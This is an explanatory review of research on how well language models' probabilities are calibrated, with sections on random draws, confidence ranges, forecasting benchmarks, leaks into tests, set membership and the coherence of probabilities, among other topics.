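GPT-4o's distance of 0.40 on the marbles means its probabilities were off by about 28 points on average. None of the twelve models did better than the random split on marbles or stories. The GPT models' results on the stories are harder to interpret because these models put much of their probability on words outside the list, which adds to the distance.

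A third measure, entropy, shows how spread out the probabilities are. An even split between two colours has an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty about one colour has an entropy of 0. Instruction tuning made the open models more likely to name a listed colour, but cut their entropy on the marble questions by an average of 0.50 bits, to less than half that of the correct probabilities.

The models' answers also depended on which colour words were used and in what order. When purple came before white, GPT-4o mini put most of its probability on purple in all 100 test cases, although white was more common in half of them. When white came first, it favoured the more common colour in 99 of 100 cases. Llama 3.1 8B tended to favour whichever colour came second.

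Lovering and colleagues also looked at how often each number appears in a large collection of web text. In base models, a bigger difference in frequency between the two numbers went with worse calibration on the marbles (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.71). In the GPT models, it went with better calibration (−0.40 to −0.61). The size of the numbers, rather than their frequency, may explain both patterns. Small numbers tend to be more common, so two numbers that differ a lot in frequency often differ a lot in size. When they do, a model that always favours the larger number is closer to the truth, and one that splits its probability evenly is further from it.

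### When the likelier colour is the right answer

Newer models did no better in a follow-up, Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), which used 10,000 new examples per model. GPT-5.2 always favoured the more numerous colour, and GPT-4.1 mini almost always favoured the first colour listed. GPT-4o still had the smallest average error. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 provided token probabilities only with reasoning turned off, so the results don't show how they would answer after reasoning.

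One could object that GPT-5.2's behaviour is sensible. With 51 blue and 98 red marbles, always guessing red is right 66% of the time, while guessing red 66% of the time and blue 34% of the time is right only 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²). If a user wants a single guess and cares only whether it is right, the model should always name the more common colour.

The objection fails if someone reads the token probability as a confidence. If the true chance of red is about 50%, a confidence of 99.7% in red has an expected squared error of 0.49, compared with 0.25 for a confidence of 50%. The objection also fails if the user wants a random draw, or if many users ask the same question. Lovering and colleagues give the example of a model that always recommends the same restaurant in a city with hundreds of equally good ones. Nor does the objection justify GPT-4o mini's preference for purple, which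 is often the worse guess.

The marble test measures the probabilities before any token is picked, and GPT-4o's were already lopsided, so the way a program picks tokens doesn't explain the result either. *Heads or Tails* (2025) describes how picking can exaggerate a preference, since always taking the most probable token turns a slight lean towards "Heads" into heads every time.

### Drawing outcomes at random

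Written reasoning can help a model find the right proportions without making its choice random. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) includes examples from Llama 3.1, which had to return 1 with 75% probability and 0 otherwise. In one reply, the model proposed flipping a fair coin three times and returning 0 only if all three came up heads, which would give 1 with 87.5% probability. It then assumed that the flips were tails, heads, tails. In another reply, it correctly decided to return 1 for numbers from 0 to 0.75 and 0 for numbers from 0.75 to 1, but then deliberately chose a number from the larger range.

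*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the problem to generating random numbers rather than to the particular distribution, because turning random numbers into draws from a distribution is a deterministic calculation. In its tests, models asked to write a multiple-choice question heavily favoured "C" instead of choosing evenly among the letters. When a model made three draws in one reply in *Failure to Mix* (2025), how often the third draw gave a certain outcome rose and fell erratically as the requested probability increased, which suggests that the earlier draws influenced the third.

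If a model can run code, it can use a random number generator to make the draw. Alternatively, the model can state the probability and the surrounding program can make the draw. In both cases the model only has to calculate the probability, which models do well.

### Ranges that should contain the truth

Some questions ask for a number and a range, for example, "How many pennies would it take to cover Pennsylvania? Give a range you are 99% sure of." If a model is calibrated, 99% of such ranges contain the true value. Coverage is the share of ranges that actually contain the true value.

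*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models' ranges contained the correct answer, using 500 estimation questions from Science Olympiad, a school competition, whose answers are powers of ten. In the main test, which used small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, 99% ranges contained the answer only 65% of the time on average. This rate hardly depended on the percentage requested. For GPT-4o mini, it was 63% for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges.

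A model could reach 99% coverage by making every range very wide, so the researchers also used a score that penalises width. The score is the width of the range plus, if the answer falls outside it, a multiple of the distance from the answer to the nearest end of the range. Lower scores are better. For 99% ranges the multiple is 200. If the answer is 10⁸ and distances are measured in powers of ten, a range from 10⁵ to 10⁷ scores 2 + 200 × 1 = 202, while a range from 10³ to 10¹¹ contains the answer and scores 8.

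The most effective correction, conformal prediction, uses questions with known answers to calculate how much to widen the model's ranges. The researchers measure how far each answer lies outside the model's range, find the distance that 99% of the answers fall within, and extend every new range by that distance at both ends. If the distance is 4 powers of ten, a range from 10⁵ to 10⁷ becomes 10¹ to 10¹¹. This brought coverage close to the requested level and cut the average score for 99% ranges by 59%. The method works only if the new questions resemble the old ones, and because it widens every range equally, it doesn't help the model recognise hard questions.

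GPT-4o mini's token probabilities contained better information than the ranges it wrote. When the researchers built ranges from the probabilities it gave to each power of ten, coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% for the three levels.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model has access to only part of its own distribution each time it answers. If that part holds 65% of the probability, even a range covering all of it will contain the truth only 65% of the time. They prove that, if this is right, asking repeatedly and combining the more extreme limits can recover the correct range. But coverage would also stay level if a model gave much the same range whatever percentage the prompt requested, just as Claude Haiku 3's confidence in LifeEval barely changed with the size of the window. Some of the shortfall may also come from the answer key, which consists of estimates.

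Larger and newer models still give ranges that are too narrow. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), models searched for information before forecasting a number and giving a 90% range. The range contained the true number 79.1% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76.4% for Grok 4, 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and 61.5% for DeepSeek V3.2. Newer models generally did better than earlier ones from the same developer.

Coverage was far lower in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), where 95% ranges contained the true value in 9% to 44% of cases, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. More reasoning made the ranges wider but didn't significantly improve coverage. The two tests used different questions and confidence levels, so the difference in coverage is weak evidence about which models are better.

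### Forecasts of real events

Nobody ever learns the true chance of a one-off event, such as a strike, so researchers can only check forecasts in groups.

*Are language models good at making predictions?* (dynomight, 2023) was an early test of GPT-4 on 5,000 questions from Manifold, a website where people bet on future events. Events that GPT-4 gave a 20% chance happened 35–40% of the time, and events it gave an 80% chance happened 60–75% of the time. This is overconfidence, which for such forecasts means giving probabilities too far from 50% in either direction. The test was harsh because some questions were about private matters, such as whether the person asking would reach an airport by 2pm.

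At a minimum, a model should beat a constant forecast, which answers every question with the rate at which such events happen. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compared models with this constant on about 1,500 questions from the betting site Polymarket. The models saw only the question and couldn't search. Four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better, and the constant scored 0.216, so the content of the questions helped the models only a little. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1.

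Some of the outcomes could have been in the training text of three of the four Claude models. The questions were meant to be about events after the models' training cutoffs, the dates when their training text ends. But the questions start in July 2025, and these three models have cutoffs between July 2025 and January 2026. Opus 4.1, with a cutoff in March 2025, still had the best score, so any advantage was probably small.

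A model can also look calibrated by keeping its forecasts close to the overall rate of each outcome. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) tested forecasts of whether a share would fall, rise or stay about level over five days. The commercial models were overconfident, with an ECE of 0.209 to 0.361, while Laya-Fin, a model trained for the task, had an ECE of 0.057. But Laya-Fin's forecasts stayed close to the overall rates, and its Brier score was no better than that of a forecaster who always gave those rates, so it had almost no information about which shares would move.

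Training can also improve forecasts that rely on research. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on about 2,100 forecasting questions that required it to search for evidence. Its ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.128, lower than that of any commercial model in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5.

### How outcomes leak into a test

Testing a model on past events is quick, but the model may have access to the outcome. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) examined this with 675 cancer trials, of which 75.4% were completed and the rest stopped early. Four models received a trial's details from a public registry and gave the probability that it would be completed.

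One leak was the enrolment figure in the trial details. Once a trial ends, the registry replaces the planned number with the actual one, and a trial that stops early has usually enrolled fewer patients. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment alone could rank the trials with an AUROC of 0.755, while planned enrolment had no predictive value (0.455).

The other leak was the models' memory. Fezzi removed each trial's title, enrolment and registry number, then asked the models to identify the trial. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of the trials and GPT-5.5 for 63%. No one could guess that number from a trial's design, so the models must have seen these trials in training.

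To find outcomes that models were less likely to have seen, Fezzi collected 136 trials that the registry first listed as completed or stopped after GPT-5.5's cutoff, on 1 December 2025. The models did worse on them. All the figures below are for prompts without enrolment:

| Model | ECE, 675 older trials | Brier score, older trials | AUROC, older trials | AUROC, 136 newer trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
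| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.899 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.061 | 0.142 | 0.844 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.080 | 0.150 | 0.828 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.251 | 0.258 | 0.716 | 0.574 |

A constant forecast of 75.4% would have a Brier score of 0.185 on the older trials, which is better than DeepSeek's score. With the full record, DeepSeek had answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. All four models were too pessimistic, with average forecasts between 66% and 71%. These calibration figures come from trials that the models could partly remember, so they may not hold for new trials.

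AUROC could have dropped because the models couldn't recall the later trials' outcomes or because those trials were harder. To separate the two explanations, Fezzi compared Claude with GPT-5.5, whose cutoff is six months earlier. If memory explained Claude's lead, the lead should be largest on trials that ended between the two cutoffs. It was only 0.01 on those trials, compared with 0.24 on trials that ended after both cutoffs. Memory therefore doesn't seem to explain Claude's lead, although the later group has just 43 trials, including nine that were stopped. Memory could still have raised all the models' scores on the older trials.

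### Models against people and markets

The safest way to prevent leaks is to ask before anyone knows the outcome. Metaculus, a forecasting website, does this in regular tournaments between AI systems ("bots") and professional forecasters. In spring 2026, each question was open to the bots for only an hour and a half, and they couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. For a yes/no question that ends in yes, the bots' score against the professionals is

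100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots give an event a 60% chance, the professionals give it 66% and it happens, the bots score −9.5. A team of the ten best bots averaged −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, meaning it gave the actual outcomes about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The average was −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 that summer, too close to zero to show which team was better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

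More reasoning helped here, unlike in the test of 95% ranges. In spring, Metaculus ran eight models at standard and higher reasoning effort, and the higher setting scored better for all eight. The scores combine calibration and resolution, so they don't show which of the two improved.

ForecastBench, another continuing test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. But the superforecasters answered different questions, in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that, with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually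 pass the human score by chance. This objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

Many of the questions come from betting sites, and the systems can see the current market price, which is already a good forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse on these questions than they would have done by copying the price. None of the forecasters, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the price.

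Market prices are well calibrated, with some exceptions. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) compared markets that people created about their own goals with markets created by others. When the price implied a 50% chance, the event happened 39% of the time in the markets about people's own goals and 47% of the time in the markets created by others. A model that copied the price would be clearly too optimistic about people's own goals and slightly too optimistic in the other markets.

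## How well do models judge whether something belongs to a set?

When a question lists the members of a set, a model only has to check whether the item is on the list. Models rarely get this wrong, but their mistakes depend on irrelevant details, such as the order of the list. Categories such as "fruit" or "furniture" are harder, partly because people disagree about what belongs in them.

### Listed sets

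Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, asked models whether a set contained a given item, for example whether {pear, plum, apple, raspberry} contains "apple". They built 22 sets of four words or numbers. Ten covered a whole category, such as the four card suits. The other twelve contained related items, such as four fruits, or unrelated ones, such as candy, amethyst, belt and pond.

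Some questions were about an item on the list. For others, the researchers removed one item, leaving three, and asked about the missing one. In a third group, they asked whether a three-item list contained an outsider, such as "East" in a list of card suits. They used every possible order of each list and 2,880 wordings. A third of the wordings were in English, and the rest were short Python programs whose output the model had to predict. Seven instruction-tuned open models each answered all 8.7 million questions with a single word, giving more than 60 million answers in total.

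| Model | Accuracy | Wrong "yes", removed item | Wrong "yes", outside item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94.67% | 5.72% | 4.36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.47% | 1.54% | 0.59% |
| Mistral 24B | 98.51% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 99.89% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 98.83% | 0.59% | 0.19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.47% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.46% | 0.07% | 0.08% |

Five of the seven models wrongly said "yes" more often to an item that had been removed from the set than to one that was never in it. For example, "North" fits with {South, East, West}, and the models sometimes answered as if it were in the set. But with the simplest English wordings, every model made fewer mistakes on lists of related words than on lists of unrelated ones. With some Python wordings, though, most models did worse on related numbers than on unrelated ones.

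The order of the list also mattered. Llama 3.3 70B correctly denied that "East" was in (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) but got the question wrong when the list was (Hearts, Spades, Clubs). For a few percent of the questions, at least one order of the list led to a wrong answer. Some models did better when the list came before the item, and others when it came after. None of the 480 simplest English wordings worked perfectly for all seven models. The models tended to fail on different questions, except for the two 70-billion-parameter Llamas, which tended to fail on the same ones.

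A model receives a set as a sequence of tokens, so changing the order or wording slightly changes its activations and therefore its probability of "yes". Words with related meanings also tend to have similar activations, which could lead the model to mistake a missing item for one that is present. This explanation is plausible, but Hergert and colleagues didn't examine the models' activations to test it.

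### What the mistakes imply for confidence

Hergert and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence. They always took the most probable token, so reordering a list counts as changing the answer whether it moves the probability of "yes" from 52% to 48% or from 99% to 1%. Averaging the probability of "yes" over several orders might give a better confidence figure, as averaging over phrasings did for Kissling and colleagues.

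If Llama 3.1 8B had given every answer a confidence of 99.47%, its overall accuracy, it would have been perfectly calibrated on the test as a whole, but only because calibration errors in different groups cancel. It was right about 98.5% of the time on removed items, so it would have been overconfident on them by about 1 point, with nearly three times as many mistakes as its confidence implied. It would have been almost exactly calibrated on outside items and underconfident by about 0.3 points on listed ones. A program that requires 99% confidence would accept all these answers, even though those about removed items are only about 98.5% accurate.

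The share of questions whose right answer is "yes" matters even more. In this test it was about 70%. Suppose a bank uses the model to check 1,000 customers against a list that includes only one of them, and the model wrongly answers "yes" for 1.54% of the others. It flags about 15 customers by mistake along with the real match, so a "yes" is right only about 6% of the time, even though the model's overall accuracy is 98.5%.

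### Sets with mixed meanings

Akhbari, Gawali and Dronen (2024), in *SETLEXSEM CHALLENGE*, tested whether models could combine two sets. The tasks included listing everything in either set (the union) and everything in both (the intersection). In one version, each set had its own theme, such as mammals in one and vehicles in the other. In another, the researchers swapped half the words, so that both sets mixed the two themes. One such pair was {appearing, nan, grandpa, turnout} and {presence, gramps, appearance, granny}. They ran this comparison only on Claude Haiku, which they told to reason step by step:

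| Sets | All four tasks | Union | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One theme each | 91.8% | 91.6% | 91.1% |
| Random words | 81.1% | 80.1% | 86.7% |
| Themes swapped | 71.9% | 88.6% | 50.1% |

Swapping barely affected the union but almost halved accuracy on the intersection. In most cases the two sets probably shared no words, so the correct intersection was empty. If so, most mistakes were claims that a word was in both sets when it was in only one. This resembles wrongly answering "yes" about a removed item, because a word like "granny" in one set has closely related words in the other.

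Across all seven models in the main test, accuracy fell from 90% for sets of two to 54% for sets of sixteen. This drop doesn't show that individual judgments get harder as lists grow, because one wrong word makes the whole answer wrong. A model that judges each word separately and gets 97.5% of the judgments right would handle all four words in two sets of two correctly 90% of the time. At 98.1%, it would handle all 32 words in two sets of sixteen correctly only 54% of the time. However, Hergert and colleagues did see more errors on single questions in preliminary tests with larger sets.

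### Probabilities for presence in a list

In *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) gave models a list of half the items in a category, such as birds, and compared the token probabilities of "present" and "absent" for each item in the category. The fan effect is a finding from psychology that people take longer to recognise a fact when its parts also appear in many other facts they have learned. The researchers expected models to have similar difficulty with typical members of a category.

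When a bird was missing from the list and the model judged it absent, two models, Mistral and SOLAR, gave "absent" a lower probability for typical birds than for unusual ones. Roberts and colleagues compare this to searching a deck of cards. You are certain a card is there once you find it, but if you don't find it, you may have overlooked it, and a common card is easier to overlook than a strange one. Items that were on the list didn't show the effect, as expected under this explanation.

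Four other models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, showed no significant effect. Roberts and colleagues also saw the results before choosing the cut-offs for which answers to analyse, which weakens the finding. They didn't compare the probabilities with accuracy, so the finding doesn't show miscalibration. Lower confidence about typical items would be appropriate if models make more mistakes on them.

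Nobody seems to have repeated these list tests on models from 2026. Newer models can write out a comparison of the item with each member of the list, which should help, or they can run a program that checks the list exactly. Hergert and colleagues' Python questions required models to predict a program's output without running it.

### Categories without a sharp edge

Most everyday categories have no list of members. In *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (2007), Hampton calls a concept vague if its category has no clearly defined boundary. For example, no exact height makes a person tall, and nouns such as "chair" and "vegetable" also lack clear boundaries. In McCloskey and Glucksberg's *Natural categories* (1978), people answered questions such as "Is an olive a fruit?" twice, weeks apart. They changed their answers about borderline items up to 22% of the time, according to a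 psychology textbook chapter, *Nature of Categories*.

Membership is different from typicality, which is how good an example of the category something is. A penguin is an atypical bird, but it is certainly a bird. An olive is a borderline fruit, so its membership is in doubt, a case of what psychologists call graded membership. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch measured typicality in 1975 by asking 209 people to rate more than 500 items from 1 (most typical) to 7 (least typical).

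People's judgments of typicality and category membership are closely related. Hampton's *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (1998) reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data and found that the chance of people saying an item belonged to a category rose with its typicality along a fairly regular curve. Some items departed from this curve, partly because people rate unfamiliar things as less typical even when they belong.

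A model's token probabilities can reflect how typical something is of a category, rather than the model's confidence that it belongs. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) measured the probability of a category word such as "bird" after a phrase about one of its members. The probabilities tended to follow Rosch's typicality ratings. If they were read as confidence in membership, a model would seem unsure whether penguins are birds, when its training text may only have contained fewer sentences that call them birds.

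*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) found a much weaker link using a different measure. It grouped 1,049 items by how similar their activations were in more than 40 models. The groups matched human categories far better than chance, but the correlation between an item's closeness to its category and its human typicality rating was below 0.2 in most models. The study measured how models represent words, not how they answer questions, so it doesn't show that models would rate typicality badly if asked.

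### What counts as right when people disagree

A model's calibration on borderline items depends on how the answer key is made. Suppose 60% of people call each of ten items a fruit, and a model answers "yes" to all ten with 60% confidence. If the key follows the majority, the model is right every time and its confidence is 40 points too low. If the key is the answer of one randomly chosen person, the model is right 60% of the time on average and its confidence is perfectly calibrated. A botanist's key might give another result.

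Prompts can avoid this ambiguity by naming the standard. "Is an olive a fruit in botany?" has a definite answer. A survey can check the answer to "Would most people call an olive a fruit?", and the answer to "What share of people would call an olive a fruit?" measures how much people disagree. But models may not separate these questions well. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asked models whether they agreed with a statement and whether most people would, and the two answers differed only about 10% of the time.

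*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) shows how much models' accuracy depends on disagreement among people. Thirteen models sorted texts into categories, and the researchers compared each result with a held-out person's label. Average agreement was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. If confidence is meant to be the chance that another person would agree, a confidence of 90% on both kinds of text is too high for the ambiguous ones, even if the model's answers are as reasonable as anyone's.

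On texts that divided people, the models also disagreed more with one another, and most were more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Disagreement between models, or between a model's answers to different prompts, could therefore be a sign that a question is vague, but it could also mean that the models don't know the answer.

### Categories inside categories

Every biological species belongs to a genus, every genus to a family, and every family to an order. A model's confidence that a bird belongs to a family must therefore be at least as high as its confidence that the bird belongs to any one species in that family. This is the same subset rule that the conjunction fallacy violates. If a model gives 60% to house sparrow and 25% to tree sparrow, it must give the sparrow family at least 85%, because a bird can't be both species.

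Accuracy has to follow the same pattern. In *Hierarchy-Aware Supervised Uncertainty Estimation for Black-box LLM Taxonomic Reasoning*, Xie, Lesperance and Taylor (2026) studied a system in which GPT-4o identified rare arthropods, such as insects and spiders, from written descriptions of photographs. It started with the class and worked down towards the species, stopping when it was unsure:

| Rank | Answers given | Right (approx.) | Accuracy |
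|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 950 | 918 | 96.6% |
| Order | 922 | 804 | 87.2% |
| Family | 745 | 516 | 69.3% |
| Genus | 223 | 101 | 45.3% |
| Species | 55 | 25 | 45.5% |

The number of right answers falls at each narrower rank, as the nesting rule requires. Accuracy is slightly higher for species than for genus, but GPT-4o named a species for only 55 animals, probably the easier ones. Models do much better when the question includes the name of the species. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025), five leading models classified 21,955 species with 94.9% accuracy.

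GPT-4o's token probabilities barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.57 when Xie, Lesperance and Taylor pooled all ranks. They also trained small networks to predict correctness from the activations of a second, open model, and the best of these scored 0.75 to 0.80. Most of that gain may come from recognising the rank, since giving each answer the average accuracy of its rank alone would score about 0.78 on the counts in the table. When the researchers scored each rank separately and averaged the results, the trained networks fell to around 0.5, which is chance, while the token probabilities scored 0.62.

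In July 2026, *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy* (DanRKAlex, 2026) reported a smaller test, which asked six newer models how many species various bird genera, families and orders contain. This tests the sizes of nested sets rather than the membership of any one bird, but a similar rule applies, since a genus can't have more species than its family. Each question was in a separate session, so a model couldn't look back at its earlier answers to make them consistent. Models gave low, middle and high estimates for each question. The low estimate was meant to have a 10% chance of being above the true number, and the high estimate a 90% chance.

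Only two answers strictly broke the rule, both from Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini sometimes treated a genus and its family as the same size, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 didn't. GPT-4o had the lowest expected calibration error, but only because its confidence and accuracy were both nearly constant and happened to match.

The test has too few questions, 54 per model, to rank the best models. In another post about the project, *testing whether llms know what they don't know*, Sonnet 5 was both consistent and right in 22 of 28 cases and Opus 4.8 in 19, a gap that could easily be due to chance. DanRKAlex estimates that telling these two models apart would take over 3,000 questions. Parts of the answer key are also unsettled because ornithologists keep splitting and merging species. Opus did best on disputed groups such as the hawks of the genus *Accipiter*.

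### When several answers are right

Some questions ask for any one member of a set, such as "What is an over-the-counter drug I can take for a headache?" *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni et al., 2026) uses this question to show how sampled agreement can fail. Suppose that in 20 samples a model names ibuprofen 12 times, acetaminophen 6 times and something wrong twice. Its answers are right 90% of the time, but its sampled agreement is 60% for ibuprofen and only 30% for acetaminophen.

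When a question has several right answers, the user wants to know how likely it is that a given answer, such as acetaminophen, is one of them. Agreement between samples instead estimates how likely the model is to give that answer again. If only one answer is right, variation between samples is a sign of uncertainty, but if several are right, the samples may vary simply because the model can produce more than one of them.

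To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues wrote 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers. Many had the form "Name one person who received this award between these years", so widening the range of years added right answers without changing the topic. Llama 3.1 70B gave these results:

| | 1 right answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
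| Sampled agreement | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% |
| P(True) | 79.2% | 79.0% | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.1% | 92.3% |

As accuracy rose by 14 points, sampled agreement fell by 15, so it went from slightly overconfident to 26 points underconfident. P(True) and stated confidence fell only a little, and because both started far too high, they ended up closer to accuracy. All three measures fell while accuracy rose, which makes it harder to rank answers by confidence when questions with one right answer are mixed with questions that have several.

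Sampled agreement fell more for larger models. It fell by 15 points for Llama 3.1 70B and by 6 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues attribute this to larger models' greater knowledge, since a model that can name six prizewinners can vary its answer, unlike one that can name only one.

Some sets have a member so typical that nearly all models choose it. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of many categories. When asked for a tree, 95% of the models said oak, while 31% of American students in an earlier study named oak first. A model that always says oak would have a sampled agreement near 100%, although many other trees would be equally correct.

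The repair that Wang and colleagues propose is to add up the token probabilities of the answers the model produces:

confidence = P(answer 1) + P(answer 2) + …

If ibuprofen has a probability of 0.6 and acetaminophen 0.3, the sum is 0.9. When a model is very uncertain, its probability is spread over many answers, so 20 samples cover only a small part of it. Twenty different guesses with a probability of 0.01 each add up to 0.2. The method needs the original probabilities. If you rescale them to add up to 1 over the sample, or add up the shares of samples instead, the total is always 1, so the AUROC in the test was exactly 0.5.

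On questions with one right answer, the repair had an AUROC of 0.805, about the same as sampled agreement (0.802). On the full mixture it scored 0.767, compared with 0.753 for sampled agreement, a real but small gain. The repair can also overstate confidence, because it adds the probabilities of wrong answers to those of right ones. If a question has one right answer and the model gives two candidates 45% each, the sum is 90%, although neither candidate should get more than about 45%. The AUROC scores above wouldn't show this overestimate.

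A user can instead ask a set-membership question, such as whether acetaminophen is an over-the-counter headache drug. P(True) does this, and its confidence depended much less on the number of right answers. But it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.729 on questions with one right answer and 0.667 on the full mixture.

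## Do a model's probabilities fit together?

A model's probabilities often don't fit together. When researchers ask a model about a statement and its negation in separate prompts, the two probabilities can add up to well over or well under 100%. The mismatch is small for some recent models and large for others, and in some tests it nearly disappears when the model gets all the related questions at once.

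Such mismatches are failures of coherence, and researchers can find them without an answer key. Nobody knows whether it will rain in London on a given day ten years from now, but the probabilities of rain and of no rain still have to add up to 100%. Most tests rely on one of three rules:

| Linked questions | Rule | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| A statement and its negation | They add up to 100% | "Supported" 70%, "not supported" 60% |
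| A full set of alternatives, of which exactly one is true | They add up to 100% | Win 50%, draw 40%, loss 30% |
| A specific claim and a more general one | The specific claim is never more probable | Rain on Monday morning 30%, rain on Monday 20% |

In most of these tests, the model answers each question in a separate session, without access to its other answers. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, point out that the rules of probability alone don't require answers from separate sessions to agree. So if the probabilities don't fit together, users can't treat them as a single set, but the mismatch doesn't show that the model holds contradictory beliefs.

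### A certain loss

Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, and a program treats each probability as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The program buys both tickets for $1.30. Exactly one pays, so the program loses $0.30 whether the claim is true or false. If the probabilities were 0.4 and 0.3, the program would lose $0.30 by selling both tickets, because it would collect $0.70 and owe $1.

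A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a profit. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Few programs bet on a model's answers, but incoherent answers can also lead to contradictory actions. If a model gives both a claim and its negation probabilities above 50%, a program that accepts any statement above that threshold would accept both.

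*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses the theorem to measure how incoherent a model's probabilities are. The measure is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked, where a ticket's stake is the amount it pays out. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, the bettor sells half a ticket on each statement and makes $0.15. The measure also equals the smallest correction that makes the probabilities coherent. Here, that means lowering each by 0.15, to 0.55 and 0.45.

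When many events are linked, a program searches for the best combination of bets. In one of Andrews and Sarkar's cases, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a share's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the next, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. The bettor spreads the dollar over three tickets and so makes a third of that difference, about $0.011.

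### Human-like errors in early chat models

In 2024 Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs were about English weather, and the other half were mostly political, such as Britain leaving the European Union and Greece leaving it. The models gave separate probabilities for each event, for both, for either, and for one without the other. The researchers combined these into eight expressions that should equal zero, including

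P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

and

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

The first expression adds two terms and subtracts two. The second adds two and subtracts one, leaving one surplus positive term. In earlier experiments with people, balanced expressions averaged close to zero, those with one surplus term were positive, and those with two surplus terms were about twice as high. All four models showed the same pattern. The larger models deviated less, but none was coherent.

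The models' answers also varied like people's. When Zhu and Griffiths asked each question five times at temperature 1, the answers varied most for events with middling probabilities and least for those with probabilities near 0 or 1.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) compare GPT-4's results with the human ones in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, and argue that the ways a system breaks the rules of probability can help explain how it arrives at its answers. However, the pattern in the expressions has more than one possible cause. A model that answered 50% to everything would score zero on balanced expressions, 0.5 on those with one surplus term and 1 on those with two. The pattern does suggest that something pulls the models' answers towards the middle.

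### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu and Griffiths explain the pull with the Bayesian sampler, a theory that psychologists developed for people. It assumes that a judge has coherent underlying probabilities but can't read them directly. To judge an event, the judge draws *N* samples from memory or imagination and counts the *x* samples in which the event happens. Because a few samples can mislead, the judge also applies a prior, a starting assumption that works like adding *b* imaginary samples in which the event happens and *b* in which it doesn't:

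judgment = (*x* + *b*) / (*N* + 2*b*)

On average, *x* is *N* times the underlying probability, so

average judgment = *N*/(*N* + 2*b*) × underlying probability + *b*/(*N* + 2*b*).

With *N* = 10 and *b* = 1, an underlying probability of 0% becomes 8.3% on average, 50% stays at 50%, and 100% becomes 91.7%.

We can see the effect on the second expression above by replacing each probability with its average judgment. The underlying probabilities cancel because they are coherent. Each term also contributes a constant of 1/12, or 0.083. Two of these constants are added and one is subtracted, which leaves 0.083. An expression with two more added terms than subtracted ones is off by 0.167, and an expression with equal numbers of each is not off at all.

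The theory predicts that the judged probabilities of a statement and its negation should still add up to 1 on average (10/12 + 2/12), while those of three alternatives should add up to 1.083 (10/12 + 3/12). It also explains why repeated answers vary most when the underlying probability is near 50%. Their standard deviation is about 13 percentage points at 50%, but only 8 at 10%.

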